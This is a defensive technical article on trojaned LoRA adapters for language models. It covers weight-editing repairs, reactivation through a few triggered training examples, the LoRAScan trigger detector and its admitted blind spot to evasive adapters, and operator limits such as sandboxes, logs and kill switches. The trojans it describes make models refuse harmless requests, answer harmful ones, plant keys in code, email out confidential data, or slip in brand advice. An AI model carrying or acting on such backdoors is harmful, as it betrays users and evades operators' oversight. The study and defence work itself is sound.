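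W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Nothing remains along b, and the refusal outputs do not change. Take b = (0.6, 0.8) again and suppose that the first output represents refusing. Then u = (0, 0.8), and the output (5, 0) becomes (5, −3.75). The refusal output is still 5, whereas plain projection would have lowered it to 3.2, but the second output moves further than it would under plain projection. The trigger's effect, (3, 4), becomes (3, −2.25), so the part of it in the refusal output remains.

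This is a problem if the trojan is meant to make the model refuse ordinary requests. NEEDLE was least effective against these trojans, leaving attack success rates of 12% and 16% on a Qwen model. It reduced attack success to 0% for trojans that insert a secret key into code.

A reviewer who already knows the trigger can reject the adapter, so NEEDLE makes more sense for a team that discovers a trojan after merging the adapter and building a product on the merged model.

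Fu and Gao also report results for NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch, but they rewrote both methods as edits to B. Their figures, such as the 27.5% attack success remaining after NEEDLE, are for the rewritten versions.

Li and Kim designed **BD-VAX** for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor what the trojan does. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect adapter and invents a different trojan for each pair. The defender trains one copy in each pair on clean examples and the other on the same examples plus the invented trojan. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's shows which weights the invented trojan changed. Weights that change strongly, and in the same direction for all six invented trojans, are probably ones that any trojan would use. The defender uses this to choose 35% to 40% of the adapter's feed-forward changes to set to zero, then trains the adapter on about 200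 clean examples to repair the damage.

Such a large cut seems necessary because the changes that created the trojans were highly redundant. In a Llama 2 model, Li and Kim had to remove the changes to at least 12 consecutive feed-forward blocks before a trojan stopped working. The trojan also kept working when they moved the changes to different layers.

The table shows average attack success rates over five trojans of each kind.

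| Model and trojan | Untreated | Clean training only | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hostile answers | 28% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B, hostile answers | 52% | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82% | 52% | 65% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 88% | 70% | 83% | 13% |

(The paper gives 84.75% as the untreated average in the last row, but the five rates it lists average 87.7%.)

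Fine-Pruning here means deleting randomly chosen parts and then training on clean data, which differs from the procedure Fu and Gao tested. A claim that an adapter has been through Fine-Pruning is therefore of little use without details of the procedure.

After BD-VAX, the 7B model scored as well as a clean one on eight general benchmarks and a little lower on a test of conversation. These benchmarks do not measure whether a medical or coding adapter would keep its specialist skills after losing a third of its feed-forward changes. BD-VAX worked less well when Kim and colleagues tried it on two newer models, where attacks still succeeded 38% and 28% of the time on average.

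### Reactivation

A trojan may still be partly present after its trigger stops working. In Fu and Gao's main test, the one-direction repair left the trigger's effect on what the adapter adds at 58% of its original size. The model stopped producing the attacker's command because the remaining effect was too weak to change its answer.

Fu and Gao tested how easily further training could cause reactivation, the return of a suppressed trojan. They merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new, untrained adapter and trained it on five triggered examples. Each pass through the five examples is one epoch.

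| Starting point | Before training | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never trojaned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One-direction projection | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SVD truncation | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning, four components | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-sided projection, one direction per side | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| Six directions removed on both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% |
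| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Six directions removed, clean adapter added | 0% | 1% | 43% |

The projection, truncation and pruning rows that reach 92% or more after one epoch use only 12 test prompts, so 92% means 11 of 12 worked. The other rows use 50 prompts and three training runs.

Most repaired adapters relearned the trojan in one epoch, while the clean base model needed two, so the repair left the attacker a one-epoch head start. During the first epoch, average error on the five examples was also lower for the repaired adapter (0.40) than for the base model (2.27).

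The head start comes from what the repair leaves in the weights. When Fu and Gao set B to zero and kept the trojaned A, the model learned as slowly as the clean base. As they removed more directions from both sides, the trojan reactivated in the first epoch less and less often, and it stopped doing so once the trigger's effect had fallen to 12% of its original size.

### When reactivation matters

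This training requires the ability to change the model's weights and examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's output. Someone with both could put the same trojan into a clean model with one more pass over the five examples. Reactivation is therefore a minor worry for an operator who repairs an adapter, freezes the file and checks its hash before each deployment.

It matters more if training continues after the repair on data that outsiders can influence, such as when a company retrains its assistant every month on customer conversations or lets clients upload their own training files. The original attacker could then send in a few triggered examples, and an amount too small to affect a clean model might be enough to revive the old trojan. The experiment doesn't show how few would be enough in practice, because it used only triggered examples, while a real training set would also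 contain thousands of ordinary ones.

Anyone who receives a repaired adapter labelled "clean" and trains it further takes on the same risk. Whoever shares such an adapter should say that it once contained a trojan, and users should repeat the behavioural tests after each round of training. Fu and Gao also recommend regular reactivation tests, but these require the trigger, so a reviewer can't run them on a trojan whose trigger was never found.

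### The stronger repair

Fu and Gao's strongest method, shown in the last row of the table, removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both B and A and replaces them with the strongest parts of a clean adapter. The attack success rate after two epochs falls from 100% to 43%. In the smaller test with 12 prompts, the rate was 25% after two epochs, but a third epoch raised it to 100%.

Nearly all of the combination's performance comes from the clean adapter, which on its own reached 42% after two epochs, practically the same as the combination. Judging by the sizes that Fu and Gao report, what remains of the suspect adapter makes up less than 2% of the combined adapter's squared norm. The combination's perplexity of 6.5 is also slightly worse than the clean adapter's 6.1.

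Fu and Gao describe the method as training-free, which is true only if the defender already has a suitable clean adapter. A defender who has one could use it and delete the suspect file. Training the clean adapter took about nine minutes on their small model. They also tried one trained on only 100 examples, which took just over a minute, but the trojan then came back in 81% of tests after two epochs.

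### Further clean training

A defender can keep training the suspect adapter on clean examples, instead of editing the weights directly, and hope that the trojan fades. Dong and colleagues tried this on three of their trojaned adapters for up to 3,750 steps, twice their usual amount of training. All three kept a high attack success rate, and the one made by merging (FUSION) was the most resistant.

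Training on clean examples hardly weakens the response to the trigger, because those examples rarely contain it. Results elsewhere vary. In the BD-VAX experiments, training on 200 clean examples cut the success of hostile-answer trojans by half or more but was much less effective against refusal trojans. Kim and colleagues found average success rates of 65% to 69% after clean training, though the rates varied very widely between trojans.

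Training works better when the defender knows the trigger and can add it to clean examples, so that the model learns to ignore it. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Gemma, this reduced the success rates of hostile-answer and refusal trojans to 0.5% or less, but the two trojans that insert a key into code remained at 84% and 92%. The training examples were general instructions, so the model had probably seen too few coding requests with the trigger. Clean training therefore has to cover the kind of task the trojan affects, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trojan can't be sure which task that is.

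### When the base model already contains the trojan

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies the reverse situation, where the base model contains the trojan and the adapter is clean. This can happen when a team merges an untrusted adapter into its base model and then trains its own adapter on top.

The experiments covered three trojaned text classifiers, based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, with two triggers and three tasks. Clean LoRA training left the attack success rate between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations. Full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the trojaned weights, gave lower rates in many combinations but was unreliable, with rates from 9% to 100%.

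Earlier work mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is that LoRA's changes are too weak and point in the wrong directions. In a simplified model with one layer, the adapter overrides the trojan once its strength s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of the adapter's change. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff measures how much the adapter favours the correct answer, after subtracting the adapter's own response to the trigger. If σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ and ρ_bd is twice ρ_eff, the adapter would need to act at 40 times its trained strength. Increasing the strength of an ordinary adapter eventually stopped a trojan in LLaMA, but very high strengths also reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

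Their remedy, RoRA, randomly switches off some of the base weights while the clean adapter trains, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also discourages the adapter from reusing the base model's main directions, and after training it scales up the adapter's changes to match the base weights. For LLaMA with a rare-word trigger, attack success on a film-review task fell from 100% to 2%, and accuracy on clean inputs dropped by less than three points. On a grammar task with a whole sentence as the trigger, attack success was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. A team that merged in a doubtful adapter but still has the original base model would do better to train the new adapter on that original.

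## Monitoring an adapter in use and limiting what it can do

An operator may accept an adapter despite some doubt, perhaps because it passed every test but comes from an unknown publisher. The operator can still screen inputs for signs of a trigger and restrict what the model's output can do.

### How LoRAScan works

LoRAScan, which Obidov, Guo and colleagues presented in August 2026, checks each prompt before the model answers it. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or what the trojan does. The method uses only the first half of the adapter's calculation, in which A turns the model's internal vector into r numbers at every token. A trigger tends to make these numbers very large at a few tokens, while in ordinary text they are more even across tokens.

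Each matrix that the adapter changes in a particular layer counts as one site, so an adapter that changes Q and V in 32 layers has 64 sites. The operator prepares the detector in four steps:

1. Run 40 ordinary prompts from a public set of general instructions through the model with the adapter loaded.
2. For each site and prompt, compute a spike score, s = M ln(1 + M/m). M is the size of A's output at the token where it is largest, and m is the average size over all tokens.
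3. Keep the 5% of sites whose scores vary least across the 40 prompts, which is about three of the 64.
4. Combine the scores from those sites for each prompt, and set a threshold well above the usual result.

For each new prompt, the detector takes the spike score at each watched site, subtracts that site's average over the 40 prompts, and divides by the site's standard deviation. It rejects the prompt if the average of these results is above the threshold.

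Suppose a site usually has M = 2 and m = 1, which gives a score of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a trigger raises M to 4 at one token and m to 1.2, the score rises to 5.9, more than seven standard deviations above normal. If every token had a value of 4 instead, the score would be only 2.8, because the formula gives a higher score to a spike than to a general rise. At an erratic site with a standard deviation of 5, the same spike would be less than one standard deviation above normal, so the method uses the steadiest sites.

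### What LoRAScan caught

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 trojaned adapters, one for each combination of five chat models, five attacks and three behaviours. The models were DeepSeek LLM 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OpenChat 3.5 and Vicuna 13B. The behaviours were answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and giving negative answers. The triggers were words and phrases, some with several parts that had to appear in order.

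LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs. It wrongly rejected 3.41% of 12,475 clean inputs, and its highest false alarm rate for any model and behaviour was 7.3%. Preparation took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

The choice of sites made a large difference:

| Sites watched | Triggered inputs rejected | Clean inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiest 5% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
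| All sites | 81.2% | 2.3% |
| Random 5% | 54.9% | 1.5% |
| First adapted layer | 48.2% | 1.1% |
| Last adapted layer | 12.4% | 1.7% |

The false alarm rate is much higher than the threshold was meant to allow. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% would exceed the threshold. Forty general prompts are probably too few, or too unlike the test inputs, to show how much clean scores vary.

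At a false rejection rate of 3.41%, a service with 10,000 clean prompts a day would reject 341 of them. The operator could answer rejected prompts with the adapter switched off and save them for review. If many share a word or topic, it is worth testing as a possible trigger.

The false alarm rate could be different for a useful adapter. All 75 adapters contained trojans, and the study did not test any advertised skill. A medical adapter might react strongly to drug names simply because it learned about drugs. An operator can prepare the detector with prompts from the adapter's own field, but if some of those prompts contain the trigger, the detector may treat the trigger's effect as normal.

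The detector also relies on a trigger standing out at a few tokens. A trigger such as a writing style or a broad topic might spread its effect over the whole prompt. The experiments tested neither such triggers nor attackers who know the method. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an adapter to avoid the spikes, so the 98.49% applies only to attackers who did not try to avoid them.

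Monitoring is harder for agents because a trigger can arrive in a file or web page halfway through a task, so the operator would have to check the prompt again at every step. If each check had an independent 3.41% chance of a false alarm, half of all clean 20-step tasks would produce at least one false alarm. Successive prompts in a task share most of their text, so the real figure could be quite different, but an operator should measure it before relying on the detector.

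### Why to keep the adapter separate

LoRAScan needs the r numbers that A outputs, which the software computes only while the adapter is separate from the base model. After a permanent merge, each layer multiplies its input by the single matrix W + (α/r)BA without computing A's output separately. An operator who kept the adapter file could still calculate that output alongside the merged model, but would lose some of the speed gained by merging. Someone who received only the merged model could not calculate it.

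Obidov and colleagues argue that merging also dilutes the trojan's signal, and they point to the weaker results of detectors that treat the model and adapter as one system. One of these, ConfGuard, looks for unusually confident answers. It caught every input that triggered a refusal, but at most 21% of those that triggered a negative answer. Another, ONION, looks for words that make the prompt less fluent, and caught 72% of triggered inputs overall. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to merging, because these detectors work so differently from LoRAScan. ONION, for example, reads only the prompt, so merging can't affect it.

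Keeping the adapter separate from the base model also makes it easier to identify and remove. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide describes commands for listing active adapters, disabling them and deleting unneeded ones. vLLM can show each adapter's base model and file location. If the adapter has been merged into the base model, the operator has to replace the whole model to remove the trojan.

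The main reason to merge an adapter is speed. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* puts the delay from switching between separate adapters at about 1 to 5 milliseconds per request. The extra matrix multiplications also take some time, but the total delay is usually worth accepting when an adapter's safety is in doubt.

vLLM can also restrict an adapter to certain target modules when it loads. The feature is meant for performance tuning, but an operator could use it to switch off feed-forward changes in an adapter that is supposed to change only attention. This would disable a trojan that depends on those changes, though not one in the attention matrices. It could also reduce the adapter's skill, so the operator should repeat the task tests.

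### Limits that work without detecting anything

An undetected trojan can act only through the tools and permissions the operator gives the model, so the following limits apply whether or not anyone suspects the adapter.

| Limit | A harm it bounds | A harm it does not bound |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to the tools and data the task needs | Deleting files unrelated to the task | Misuse of a tool the task needs |
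| Human confirmation of irreversible actions | Deleting customer records | Damage from small actions that need no confirmation |
| Running code in a sandbox | A script that wipes the computer | Insecure code that someone copies out and uses |
| A list of permitted network destinations | Uploading passwords to an attacker's server | Leaks through a permitted service |
| Logs that record the adapter version | Harm that continues because nobody can trace its cause | The first harmful action |
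| Quick removal | Further harm after someone finds the trojan | Data that has already leaked |

**Tool access.** Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) demonstrates a trojaned assistant for a drug research team. When a prompt contained confidential compound data, the assistant used a simulated email tool to send the data to an outsider, then gave a normal-looking answer. It still sent ordinary emails to the right colleagues. Removing the email tool would have prevented the leak, but the team might need it. Restricting the tool to the team's own addresses would also have prevented the leak.

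The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends giving agents the minimum access they need and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also warns against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit permission that should have expired. Its advice to start with very little access and expand it gradually is especially useful for a doubtful adapter. But a trojan may stay dormant throughout the early phases, so good behavior then is weak evidence that wider access is safe.

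**Confirmation.** According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same guidance calls for human approval of actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The rules for which calls need approval should be set in the harness, because a trojaned model could present a dangerous call as routine. The harness should also show the approver the exact command, recipient or file, since the agent's summary may leave out the harmful part.

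A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without access to the rest of the computer. If the sandbox holds only a copy of a project, an agent that deletes everything in it leaves the original intact. This protection ends when someone moves the agent's work out of the sandbox, so a person or a separate tool should review code before it goes into a product. Passwords and keys that the task doesn't need should stay outside the sandbox.

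**Network restrictions.** The operator needs rules for outgoing traffic wherever the agent's tools run. Red Hat's article says network rules would block an outgoing leak even if a malicious adapter got past the other controls, but its example rule restricts only incoming connections to the model server. In many agents the harness sends the email, and it may run on a different machine from the model server. Rules that allow connections to the mail server usually can't distinguish one recipient from another, so the email tool has to check the recipient's address.

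**Logs.** For each answer, a log should record the base model, the adapter, the adapter's strength and every tool call. It should also include the hash of the adapter file, because vLLM can replace an adapter's weights without changing its name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs. Otherwise, a trojan could delete evidence of what it did.

Red Hat points out that an attacker who can reach vLLM's loading function can load a trojaned adapter, use it and unload it in just three requests, leaving almost no trace on the server. vLLM disables the function by default, but operators sometimes copy the setting that enables it from a test system into production. Loading approved adapters from a private store when the server starts is safer.

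**Quick removal.** The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches and a way to return to the last known safe state. vLLM has a command that unloads an adapter, but it only works with the same risky setting that allows loading. An operator who follows security advice and leaves that setting off needs another method, for example blocking requests that name the adapter and restarting the server without it. If vLLM can fetch adapters automatically, the next request for an unloaded adapter could load it again.

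The operator should practise removing the adapter in advance and decide whether to replace it with the base model or an earlier adapter. After an incident, they also need to change any passwords or keys the agent could read, since stolen ones will still work after the adapter is removed.

### Harm that needs no tools

The limits on tools, code and network access don't stop the gout adapter from the first section, because it recommends a brand in the text of its answer, where users expect advice. Red Hat argues that operators should look for a trojan in the model's actions rather than its weights, but this adapter triggers no action for them to notice.

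Operators can look for slanted advice by rerunning a sample of real prompts with the adapter switched off. A program can then list the brands and links that appear only in the adapter's answers, as in the tests before deployment. Real prompts include questions from users that a probe set may miss.

In the earlier example, ten of every 10,000 questions were about gout. If the operator rechecked 100 random questions a day, the chance of including at least one gout question within 30 days would be about 95%. Somebody would still have to notice that the brand was out of place, and many patients might have read the advice by then.

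A separate model can also review answers before users see them. It should run without the untrusted adapter, since the same trigger could otherwise affect both the answer and the review. Such review works best for harms that the operator can describe in advance, such as instructions for self-harm, but the reviewer may well approve a recommendation for a real drug that is only slightly worse than the alternatives.

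### Using several adapters together

A server can host several adapters without combining them. According to vLLM's documentation, each prompt can use only one adapter at a time, so a trojan in a maths adapter does not directly affect requests that use a coding adapter. It can affect them if someone merges the two adapters, or if an agent passes the maths adapter's output to the coding adapter. vLLM can also apply an adapter automatically when a prompt contains audio or an image, so tests should include those inputs.

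Merging can carry a trojan into the combined adapter. In a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, content injection still appeared in 80% of cases after a merge with a clean coding adapter. (The paper's text gives 90%, but that figure comes from a different experiment.) The trojan that made answers about Joe Biden negative also survived merging. The positivity of those answers was 78 when both adapters were clean, 45 when the maths adapter carried the trojan and 60 when the coding adapter did.

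Testing each adapter separately could have revealed those trojans, but Ding showed in *Colluding LoRA* (2026) that adapters that each pass testing alone can make a model unsafe when combined. Each combination therefore needs its own test, with the adapters at the strengths the service will use.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of adapters. Ten approved adapters can be combined in 1,013 ways, including 45 pairs. Few operators could test them all, so a more practical approach is to list the tested combinations and have the server reject any others.

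The operator should also repeat the tests after updating the base model, even if none of the adapter files have changed, because a trojan's effect can depend on the base model. When Liu and colleagues moved their trojaned adapters from Llama 2 to its chat version, the maths adapter's content injection rate fell from 92.5% to 60%, and the coding adapter's fell from 85% to 15%. A trojan could also become stronger on a different base model.
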